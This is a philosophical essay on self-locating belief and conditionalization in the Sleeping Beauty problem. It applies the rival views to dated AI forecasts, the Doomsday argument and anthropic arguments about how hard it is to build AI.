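The argument depends mainly on the third premise. Suppose a woman says "it is raining now" at noon. At 12:05 she can think about the belief she expressed and judge that it was true. But if she repeats the sentence at 12:05, she expresses a different thought, which may be false even though the earlier one was true. Philosophers say that such thoughts have limited accessibility. In *A Conflict Between Indexical Credal Transparency and Relevance Confirmation*, Pust (2021) describes them as "not even graspable at distinct times" and holds that this follows from all three main accounts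 of indexical belief.

On the first account, an indexical belief is a belief in a special kind of proposition, which a thinker can entertain only at the right time. On the second, the thinker believes an ordinary proposition in a special way that is available only then. On the third, which is Lewis's, a believer ascribes a property to herself, such as being located on a Monday. Beauty can consider that property on Sunday, but she would then be asking whether she has it on Sunday, which is a different question from the one she faces on waking.

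Pust's claim that Beauty had no earlier credence, not even 0, is hardest to accept on Lewis's account. The set of centered worlds located on a Monday is the same whenever Beauty considers it, and it seems natural to say that on Sunday she gives it credence 0. Conditionalization can't give her a new credence either way. But if her earlier credence was 0, the rule covers her case and returns 0/0, which looks like a defect in the rule, whereas if she had no credence, her case is outside the rule's scope.

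Pust's argument threatens the reasoning on both sides of the Sleeping Beauty debate. Elga moved from the credence Beauty would have on *learning* that it is Monday to her earlier credence *given* that it is Monday. Lewis used the same link in the other direction to get from 1/2 to 2/3. Both steps fail if the thought she has before the researchers tell her the day is different from the thought she has afterwards. This helps the double halfer, whose credence stays at 1/2, because conditionalization doesn't apply and so can't be violated. Pust himself is a double halfer. However, his argument doesn't help with the road to Shangri La, where the traveler stops being certain of a historical fact.

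### Thoughts that last all day

The third premise looks too strong for a word like "today". Ackermans (2024), in *Sleeping Beauty: Why Everyone Should Be a Thirder*, points out that "today" can name a whole day, so "Today is Monday" is the same thought at 12:00 and 12:05. Someone who is unsure at 12:00 whether it is Monday, and finds out at 12:05, already had a credence in that thought and can conditionalize on it in the ordinary way.

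Ackermans attaches two conditions. The person must keep all her earlier certainties, and she must know that her indexical words still pick out the same things. The second condition can fail without any drug. Someone who knows at 11 p.m. that it is Monday and then doesn't look at a clock for a while should start to wonder whether "today" still means the same day.

This reply works only within a single day, but that is enough to restore the steps that Elga and Lewis rely on, because both compare Beauty just before and just after she learns that it is Monday. To block those steps, Pust would need the strong view that indexical thoughts change from one moment to the next. Ackermans calls this view extreme indexicalism and leaves open whether Pust holds exactly that version. On anyone's account, though, "today" refers to a different day on Monday morning than it did on Sunday night, so the reply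 does not refute Pust's claim that Beauty had no *Sunday* credence in what she thinks on waking.

Ackermans also argues that an extreme indexicalist still needs something very like conditionalization. Suppose a shop closes only on Mondays. At 12:00, a shopper gives each day of the week the same credence, so she is 6/7 confident that the shop is open today. At 12:05, she learns that it is either Monday or Tuesday. Her credence should obviously fall to 1/2, even if all her thoughts about "today" are new ones. She can get this result by imagining that she had learned this at 12:00, conditionalizing on it then, and adopting the resulting credence at 12:05.

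Pust could accept this and say that the carrying forward is a rule separate from conditionalization. He would then have to explain why Beauty shouldn't use the same rule when she learns that it is Monday. If she does, she can't remain a double halfer.

Pust's 2021 paper makes the difficulty more general by arguing that an ideally rational person is always certain of her own present credences. When she learns that it is Monday, for example, she stops being certain of "I am now unsure whether it is Monday" and becomes certain of the opposite. Learning something therefore always removes at least one of her earlier certainties.

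Taken strictly, this means that no case of learning meets Ackermans's first condition, not even learning the result of a die roll. The obvious response is to leave beliefs about one's own current credences out of the model, as Ackermans's worked example does. That seems reasonable, but it is another decision about which claims to include, like the one Kim and Titelbaum disagreed about.

### Doing without an earlier credence

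Terence Horgan's argument for 1/3 avoids the problem because every step takes place after Beauty wakes and none uses a credence from Sunday. She first sets aside the fact that she is awake and considers what the rest of her information supports. That information leaves four cases: H1, T1, T2, and heads and Tuesday (H2), when the researchers let her sleep. She gives each a preliminary probability of 1/4. She then takes account of being awake today, which rules out H2, and her credence in heads becomes (1/4) / (3/4) = 1/3. Horgan calls this synchronic updating.

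Pust (2008), in *Horgan on sleeping beauty*, had already objected to the 1/4 for H2. He takes such a probability to be how strongly someone in a possible epistemic situation ought to believe something. Anyone in such a situation ought to be certain of "I am conscious now". Beauty also knows that she is conscious today only if the researchers wake her. The probability that she is awake is therefore 1 from the start, so H2 has probability 0 and being awake rules out nothing.

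Horgan (2008), in *Synchronic Bayesian Updating and the Sleeping Beauty Problem*, answered that it doesn't matter whether anyone could be in that situation, because H2 still has a degree of evidential support of 1/4 relative to Beauty's information excluding the fact that she is awake.

This has some merit. A woman who has survived a dangerous operation can ask how likely she was to survive, although she could never have found herself dead. But she or her surgeon could have had a credence in her survival before the operation. In Pust's version of the story, Beauty has no earlier moment on Monday or Tuesday when she is conscious and doesn't yet know whether the researchers will wake her.

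Horgan and Anna Mahtani later developed the idea into "generalized conditionalization." As Horgan describes it, a person may set aside old evidence and then conditionalize on it, starting from possibilities she need not have considered earlier. Kim's example of Mercury's orbit requires a similar procedure. Pust has continued to object that degrees of support must eventually constrain what someone could rationally believe.

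Theories based on an ur-prior turn Horgan's step into a general rule. In *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) set a person's credences at any moment equal to the ur-prior conditional on all her evidence at that moment. This rule doesn't use her earlier beliefs, so Pust's 2012 argument doesn't apply to it. His objection to Horgan still applies, because it is unclear what "I exist now" could rule out if everyone who considers it must already be certain of it.

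Dogramaci and colleagues deal with this by adopting a device from Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell (2022), the *null center*. It represents the possibility that a given world is the actual one and that you are nowhere in it. Whether the ur-prior gives any probability to the null center makes the difference between the two main answers to Sleeping Beauty:

| Ur-prior | Heads, Monday | Heads, null center | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday | Heads on waking | Heads on learning it is Monday |
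|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a null center (self-indication) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Without one (self-sampling) | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

Self-indication gives the null center more probability in a world with fewer people, so existing is evidence for a world with more people. Self-sampling divides each world's whole probability among the people in it.

Both rows of the table follow conditionalization exactly. Milano (2022), in *Bayesian Beauty*, also derives the rival answers from different priors and concludes that the puzzle does not threaten the rule. The choice of ur-prior remains in dispute, and self-sampling has an awkward result if the model also includes Beauty on Sunday, when she can tell what day it is. Heads then has two centers with 1/4 each and tails has three with 1/6 each, so her credence in heads on Sunday, before the coin toss, is (1/4)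 / (1/4 + 1/6) = 3/5.

Dogramaci and colleagues also prove a result that counts against separating self-locating information from information about the world. Suppose one world contains a single person, who sees red, and another contains two people, one who sees red and one who sees blue. If your existence favors neither world, you must divide the second world's probability between seeing red and seeing blue. Seeing red then favors the first world, even though someone sees red in both. The only ways to avoid this are to let your existence favor one of the worlds or to give some center zero probability.

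Nobody could be in the position of the null center, so none of this would satisfy someone who thinks, as Pust does, that a probability must be a credence some possible person could rationally hold.

### Accuracy and evidence

In *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, Schwarz (2025) accepts that Beauty's evidence on waking supports heads only to degree 1/3, but argues that her credence should still be 1/2. He thinks rational belief depends on a person's earlier beliefs as well as her present evidence, so he asks which way of changing Beauty's Sunday beliefs is best.

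Schwarz judges update rules by expected accuracy. A person should update in the way that, by her present credences, is expected to bring her new credences closest to the truth. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace showed in 2006 that conditionalization does best by this standard in ordinary cases. When the truth of a belief depends on the time, Schwarz compares the new credences with what will be true at the later time. The rule he had defended before then does best. It starts from what the person expected to be true after the update.

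This also suggests a reply to Pust's argument. On Sunday Beauty can't have Monday's thought "today is Monday", but she can think "it will be Monday when I next wake", and this rule requires only the second thought.

The rule, applied directly to Beauty, leaves her credence in heads at 1/2 and makes her certain that it is Monday. But if the coin lands tails, she will wake on Tuesday with the same beliefs and be badly wrong about the day. Schwarz concludes that the accuracy of her beliefs at both wakings should count, so what her credence in heads should be depends on how the two accuracies are combined. Suppose x is her credence in heads, and the penalty for inaccuracy is (1 − x)² if the coin lands heads and x² if it lands tails.

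- Averaging over the two tails wakings gives an expected penalty of ½(1 − x)² + ½x², which is smallest at x = 1/2.
- Adding them up gives ½(1 − x)² + ½(2x²), which is smallest at x = 1/3.

Schwarz defends averaging with the case of Fred. While Fred sleeps, a machine scans and destroys his body and builds a copy on a moon. If a fair coin lands tails, the machine builds a second copy on another moon. Adding would require Fred to wake up 2/3 confident of tails. It would also make people steadily more confident of any theory on which they constantly split into copies, such as the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, without any evidence for it. With averaging, Beauty's credence in heads stays at 1/2 when she wakes and rises to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday, as Lewis said.

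The Fred case is good evidence against adding, though a committed thirder might accept its result. A more serious problem for the view is that Beauty can work out that her evidence supports 1/3 but must still have a credence of 1/2. Schwarz replies that earlier beliefs already influence later ones under ordinary conditionalization, whether or not the earlier beliefs are part of the present evidence.

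### What if Beauty dreams?

Several arguments for 1/3 change the story so that Beauty has a credence in H2 before she rules it out. Arntzenius's comparison with dreaming is one. In Cian Dorr's 2002 version, the researchers wake Beauty on both days however the coin lands, but after heads they use a weaker drug, so her memories of Monday return a minute after she wakes on Tuesday. When she first wakes, she gives each of the four cases credence 1/4. If a minute passes and no memories return, she rules out H2 and her credence in heads falls to 1/3.

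Bradley objected in 2003 that this Beauty can *discover* that she is in H2, because her memories may return. The original Beauty can't, because she is asleep. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, tries to avoid this objection by leaving the wakings as they were and adding a lucid dream on both mornings. Beauty knows that she is dreaming and can reason normally, but she doesn't know whether it is Monday or Tuesday. The argument then uses only steps that a Lewisian halfer seems bound to accept:

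1. During the dream, her credence in heads is 1/2. She was going to have the dream however the coin landed, so it tells her nothing about the coin.
2. She gives H2 some credence, because it may be Tuesday and the coin may have landed heads. Her credence in H1, which we can call x, is therefore less than 1/2.
3. When the researchers wake her, she rules out H2 and conditionalizes. Her credence in heads becomes x / (x + 1/2), which is less than 1/2 whenever x is.

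Ackermans gets an exact figure by also assuming that, in the dream, Monday and Tuesday are equally likely and the day is independent of the coin. Then x = 1/4, and the answer is 1/3.

The dream also answers Pust's objection to Horgan's argument, which was that Beauty is conscious only if the researchers wake her. In the dream she is conscious before they wake her, so she can have an earlier credence to update. She knows that "today" refers to the same day during the dream and after it, so ordinary conditionalization applies unless one accepts extreme indexicalism.

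Bradley's objection might still seem to apply, since Beauty can learn that she is *not* in H2 but can never learn that she is. Ackermans answers with an example in which surviving is evidence even though you could never have learned that you were dead. Suppose you have no idea which day of June it is. Someone tosses a coin and will kill you in five seconds if it landed heads, unless it is June 1. If you survive, your credence in heads should, by conditionalization, be (1/60) / (1/60 + 1/2) = 1/31. The alternative rule that would support the halfer moves all the credence in heads to June 1 and leaves it at 1/2, which is hard to believe.

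A halfer can also say that a Beauty who dreams is a different case. Ackermans replies that the dream happens however the coin lands, so remembering it is no evidence about the coin, and that the same credences should be rational for any two people with the same relevant evidence. Schwarz rejects that principle, but Ackermans argues that Schwarz's accuracy rule then gives two answers. Updating straight from Sunday to waking gives 1/2. Updating first from Sunday to the dream gives 1/4 to each of the four cases, and then updating to waking gives 1/3. Schwarz could require people always to update from their most recent credences, but then what Beauty should think about the coin would depend on whether she had dreamed.

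Schwarz has another possible reply, which depends on when the researchers erase Beauty's memory. In Ackermans's version they erase her memory of Monday however the coin lands, but in Schwarz's they do so only after tails. If Schwarz's Beauty dreamed on Tuesday after heads, she would remember being awake on Monday. When she dreams on Monday she has no such memory, so she can rule out H2 before anyone wakes her. She then learns nothing new on waking and can keep her credence in heads at 1/2. This reply protects Schwarz's answer in his version but not in Elga's, where Beauty takes the drug after every waking.

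## What the updating problem changes in arguments about extinction and AI

Arguments about human extinction and advanced AI use self-locating beliefs in two ways. Forecasts like "AI will arrive within ten years" cover a different period each time someone repeats them, so forecasters need a rule for updating beliefs in claims whose truth changes. The Doomsday argument starts from a person's place in the order of all human births, which stays the same for life. The difficulty there is whether she ever had, or should have had, a prior over that place, which a rule for updating old credences can't settle.

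### Forecasts that count from today

Suppose that at the start of 2027 a forecaster is certain that human-level AI will arrive between 2027 and 2046, and she gives each of those twenty years 5%. Her credence in "AI will arrive within ten years" is therefore 50%. When 2027 ends without human-level AI, she rules out that year and divides her credences in the other nineteen by 0.95.

At the start of 2028, "within ten years" covers 2028 to 2037. She originally gave those years a total of 50%, so her credence should now be 50/95, or 52.6%. If she treats the sentence as the claim she made a year earlier and conditionalizes, she gets 45/95, or 47.4%, which is the right credence for "by the end of 2036" but not for "within ten years". The gap widens every year. If AI has still not arrived at the start of 2036, the correct credence for "within ten years" is 50/55, or 91%, and the mistaken one is 5/55,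 or 9%.

Putting dates in the forecast solves this problem. A forecast that something will happen "by the end of 2036" doesn't change its truth value over time, so ordinary conditionalization works for it. Because the forecaster always knows the date, she can translate each undated sentence into a dated one, which is the condition Titelbaum's Proper Expansion Principle requires. Many published forecasts are already dated. The updated text of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites a mean estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus, as of March 2026, of a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points.

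### The Doomsday argument

*A Primer on the Doomsday Argument* credits the astrophysicist Brandon Carter with discovering the argument, which he did not publish, and says the philosopher John Leslie took it up. Suppose that either 200 billion or 200 trillion humans will ever live, and that ordinary evidence about wars, asteroids and technology supports a 1% credence in the smaller total. You are roughly the 100 billionth human. The question is whether your birth rank should change that 1%.

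Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random draw from the observers who actually exist in your reference class, which here is all humans. If the total is N, each rank has probability 1/N, so your rank is 1,000 times as probable on the smaller total as on the larger:

credence in the smaller total = (0.01 × 1,000) / (0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99) = 10 / 10.99, or about 91%.

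With the 5% from Metaculus in place of the 1%, the result would be about 98%.

The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) weights hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers that exist on them. Before you consider your rank, your existence favors the larger total by 1,000 to 1, and your credence in the smaller one falls to about 0.001%. Your rank then favors the smaller total by 1,000 to 1, which brings you back to 1%. You could also stay at 1% throughout by refusing to treat either your existence or your rank as evidence about the total.

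| Policy | Matching view of Sleeping Beauty | Heads on waking, then on learning it is Monday | Smaller total before considering birth rank, then after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA | Lewisian halfer | 1/2, then 2/3 | 1%, then 91% |
| SIA | Thirder | 1/3, then 1/2 | 0.001%, then 1% |
| No update | Double halfer | 1/2, then 1/2 | 1%, then 1% |

Dieks (2007) argues in *Reasoning about the future* that thirders should find the Doomsday argument ineffective and that halfers should accept that doom is imminent. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) also connect SIA with the thirder in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, and they list Lewis among the people who use SSA. The match in the last row is an inference from Bostrom's defense of the double halfer. He holds that when Beauty learns that it is Monday, she should not treat this as evidence against many more wakings to come. A person who treats an early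 birth rank the same way has no reason to move from 1%.

Dieks reaches 1% without SIA. If you forgot the date, your credences about humanity's future should change drastically, because you might be living at any point in a long history. Learning the year again would cancel the change. In a preprint of the same paper, Dieks (2005) adds that our ordinary probability judgments already reflect our place in history. If so, someone who corrects the 1% for her birth rank counts that information twice.

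The problem of losing certainties doesn't affect any of this reasoning. A person who knows that she is the 100 billionth human never has to give up that belief, unlike the woman at the clock, who has to give up "it is 12:00". The replacement rules of Titelbaum, Kim and Schwarz therefore affect the Doomsday argument only indirectly, through the answers they support in Sleeping Beauty.

### The missing prior over birth ranks

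Pust's argument that there was no earlier credence to update could matter more. The SSA calculation needs a starting probability for each birth rank. Schwarz makes this explicit when he restates Bostrom's version of the argument, in which every position within each possible history is a priori equally likely to be ours. Nobody could ever have held that credence, because by the time a child can wonder about her birth rank, she already knows a great deal about the era she lives in.

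Applying Pust's arguments to the Doomsday argument requires inference, and they fit it imperfectly. His 2012 argument concerns thoughts that last only a moment, whereas a person can think "I am the 100 billionth human" at any age. His objection to Horgan applies more directly, because it requires every probability to be one that some possible person could rationally hold.

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, try to do without the imaginary period of ignorance. Their example is a woman called Alice, whose evidence is everything that is true of her, including her birth rank k. The probability of this evidence, if N humans ever live, is

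(ε if N ≥ k, otherwise 0) × 1/N.

Here ε is the tiny chance that the person born at rank k has all of Alice's other features, and 1/N is the chance of selecting her from the N people who exist. Alice doesn't have to pretend that she once didn't know her rank. But the factor 1/N remains, so the Doomsday argument still works and gives 91% in the example above. An SIA-style factor of N would appear only if the description of Alice left out her rank, and adding the rank would then cancel it.

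To justify the factor 1/N, Brewer and colleagues imagine a professor who writes a program for drawing conclusions from its user's memories and can't predict which of the N observers will use it. The professor could hold such a credence, but it is about somebody else, and the story doesn't explain why Alice, who knows who she is, should reason from it.

A rival method from the statistician Radford Neal drops the factor 1/N and conditions only on the fact that someone with exactly these memories exists somewhere. This rules out totals smaller than k and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. Both totals in the example are larger than 100 billion, so the probability stays at 1%. Critics of the factor also point out that the last human alive could use it to argue that few people had lived before her. Brewer and colleagues accept this result, but reply that she would know far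 more about past populations than we know about future ones, so the factor would hardly change her estimate.

### What evolution shows about building AI

The choice between SSA and SIA also affects an argument about how hard it is to build AI. The argument is that blind evolution produced human intelligence, so clever engineers should be able to produce it too. Shulman and Bostrom point out that every civilization will find that evolution produced intelligence on its own planet, however unlikely this was. They compare the hypothesis that human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life to the hypothesis that it evolves on only 1 in 10^1000 of them.

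On SSA, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, our existence can't help us decide between the two hypotheses, because all such beings come from planets where intelligence evolved. Other evidence can help. Octopuses, crows and elephants developed memory and tool use outside the human line, and the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Our existence didn't guarantee that we would find such animals, so they count against some of the ways in which intelligence could be hard to evolve. They don't rule out an improbable step before that ancestor, or one between an elephant's abilities and ours.

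SIA makes the easy hypothesis 10^1000 times as likely as the hard one, if the two started out equally likely. Even if all other evidence favored the hard hypothesis by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepted SIA should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom note that many people will object to drawing such a strong empirical conclusion from almost no evidence.

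SIA also brings back some of the pessimism it removes from the Doomsday argument. We see no signs of alien civilizations, so something must usually stop life from spreading between the stars. SIA favors explanations on which observers like us are common and the obstacle comes later, such as civilizations destroying themselves before they colonize space. Katja Grace argued in 2010 that powerful AI might overcome obstacles to interstellar travel, so this reasoning should lower our credence in such AI. Shulman and Bostrom reply that SIA also strongly favors the hypothesis that we live in a computer simulation, which arguably makes Grace's point moot.

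Brewer and colleagues get a much weaker result about life in general. On their method, Alice's existence is evidence only against hypotheses on which the universe would probably contain no observers. If she instead uses Neal's method, with a prior spread evenly over orders of magnitude, her existence alone makes her 99.9% confident that life arises on more than one in a thousand suitable planets.

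Forecasters can now judge the difficulty of AI from AI systems themselves, so they need the evolutionary argument less than they did in 2012. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, calls the argument common and repeats Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that selection effects "do not cripple the evolutionary argument".

Other writers apply self-sampling to AI directly. *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* (Pereira, 2017) extends SSA to argue that superintelligent AI is less likely to come into existence. A forum post, *Will an AGI/ASI adopt the doomsday argument*, considers an AI that asks where it stands in the sequence of all AIs. If the number of AIs keeps growing exponentially, this AI is exceptionally early, which on SSA would be evidence that the growth will stop.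 Mogensen's *Doomsday rings twice* examines a related argument about humans. On this argument, we are unlikely to be among the most important people who will ever live, so if our era does seem crucial, we should be more confident that humanity won't outlast it. All three arguments, like the Doomsday argument, depend on a prior over one's own place.

*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) uses SSA differently, to argue that observations of humans are a biased sample of the environments in which AI will operate. This point about sampling would hold even if nobody had self-locating beliefs.

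### What each policy costs

Bostrom tests the policies on a version of Sleeping Beauty in which a fair coin landing tails brings a million extra wakings. On waking, a thirder is almost certain of tails, with a credence in heads of 1/1,000,002. A Lewisian halfer starts at 1/2 but becomes almost certain of heads on learning that it is Monday, with a credence of 1,000,001/1,000,002, although nobody has yet tossed the coin.

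In a second case, Beauty knows that it is Monday and that someone will toss a fair coin ten times. If it lands heads every time, the experiment ends. Otherwise, she faces a million more days of waking and forgetting. The chance of ten heads is 1 in 1,024, but by Bostrom's calculation, if Beauty is a Lewisian halfer, she should be 99.8% confident of getting them. On that view, she should therefore accept a bet that pays $1,000 for ten heads and costs her $100,000 otherwise.

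Bostrom objects to SIA with the case of the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have narrowed their candidates to two theories, and the second implies a trillion times as many observers as the first. The philosopher tells them that the experiment that would decide between the theories is unnecessary, because SIA already makes the second about a trillion times as likely as the first.

Bostrom's hybrid model avoids both results because it is a double-halfer view. He argues that it only appears to conflict with conditionalization. In his view, a Beauty who knows that it is Monday is a different "agent-part" from one who doesn't. The Beauty who doesn't know the day gave zero credence to being an agent-part that does, so her credence in heads given that she is one is undefined (0/0) and can't constrain her later credence.

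The model also has a drawback, because it makes what Beauty should think about one run's coin depend on how many other runs there are. If the researchers run the experiment twice and Beauty doesn't know which run she is in, her credence that the current run's coin landed heads is 5/12. With many runs, it approaches 1/3.

Titelbaum (2012) found another problem, in a case where the researchers also toss a coin on Tuesday that has no effect on Beauty. What should her credence be, on waking, that *today's* toss lands heads? If she gives H1 1/2, and T1 and T2 1/4 each, the answer is

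1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 5/8.

A double halfer could be holding the fair coin, about to toss it herself, and still have a credence of 5/8 in heads. A thirder's credence would be 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/2. Lewisian halfers also get 5/8, but Titelbaum thinks the result is worse for double halfers, whose main reason for their view is that facts about sleeping and waking shouldn't change anyone's credence of 1/2 that a fair coin will land heads.

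Pust replied in 2023 that thirders have an equally serious problem. If known chances fix Beauty's credences, her credence in heads should be 1/2 for Monday's toss and therefore, by the calculation above, more than 1/2 for today's. But any single toss has a 1/2 chance of heads, so her credence for today's toss should also be exactly 1/2. Everyone has to reject one of these inferences. Ackermans (2025) answers in *A double-halfer embarrassment* that thirders have a reason for their choice and double halfers don't. Beauty knows that she is awake today, which implies that either it is Monday or Monday's coin landed tails. This is evidence about Monday's toss but not about today's, so the known chance should no longer fix her credence about Monday's toss.

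This is a good reason to reject the double-halfer view of Sleeping Beauty, but it doesn't directly undermine the 1% in the Doomsday argument. The conflict disappears once Beauty knows what day it is, and people who consider the Doomsday argument know roughly when they live.

### Momentary reasoners and unconstrained priors

Grace defends conditionalization by treating each moment of a person as a separate reasoner. The woman at 12:05 learns that she comes five minutes after someone who was certain it was 12:00, and she conditionalizes on that instead of revising the earlier woman's beliefs. At the gate of Shangri La, the traveler learns only that her memories have one of two possible sources. No single reasoner loses a certainty in either case.

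On this view, Bostrom's hybrid model looks worse. Before Beauty learns the day, her credence in heads is 2/3, conditional on the next moment's reasoner knowing that it is Monday. That reasoner knows it is Monday, has the same priors and has learned nothing else, yet has a credence of 1/2 in heads. Grace objects that if reasoners may disagree like this, any sequence of beliefs would count as Bayesian. But Grace leaves open which priors these momentary reasoners should have, so the view doesn't determine whether the answer is 1% or 91%.

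Adlam (2024) argues in *Against Self-Location* that there is no right answer about those priors. She distinguishes *superficially* self-locating uncertainty from *pure* self-locating uncertainty. Someone who wakes without an alarm and wonders what time it is has the superficial kind, because each answer corresponds to a different possible world, where she slept for a different length of time. Facts about human sleep can make some credences better than others there. Pure self-locating uncertainty is about which person one is within a single world. In Elga's example, a man who believes he is Dr. Evil learns that an exact duplicate of Dr. Evil exists. No physical process put him in one body or the other, so Adlam thinks that nothing could make 1/2 the correct credence that he is Dr. Evil, and that any consistent credences are allowed.

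Adlam says this undermines the Doomsday argument, among others. Suppose someone spreads her credence evenly over the first 200 billion birth ranks and gives none to later ones, whether the total number of humans is 200 billion or 200 trillion. Her own rank is then equally probable on both totals, so her credence in the smaller total stays at 1%. Someone else may spread credence evenly over every rank and arrive at 91%. Adlam thinks neither person is irrational, but that they shouldn't use such credences to draw conclusions about the world. Adlam recommends settling credences in possible worlds first, as the Halpern-Meacham rule does, and thinks the double halfer is right about Sleeping Beauty. *Against Many Worlds* (2026) also notes that justifying a particular probability distribution is a problem throughout anthropic reasoning.

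It is doubtful whether birth rank fits Adlam's definition of pure uncertainty, which requires observers who can't tell from their experiences which observer they are, since a medieval farmer and a modern programmer can tell. Adlam assumes without argument that the uncertainty in her applications is pure. If it is superficial, what matters is how likely it is that a person with exactly your memories would be born at about rank 100 billion. That is as likely with 200 trillion humans in total as with 200 billion, so the 1% would stand, for Neal's reason. Adlam's skepticism doesn't affect the dated forecast, because uncertainty about when AI will arrive is uncertainty about which possible world is actual.
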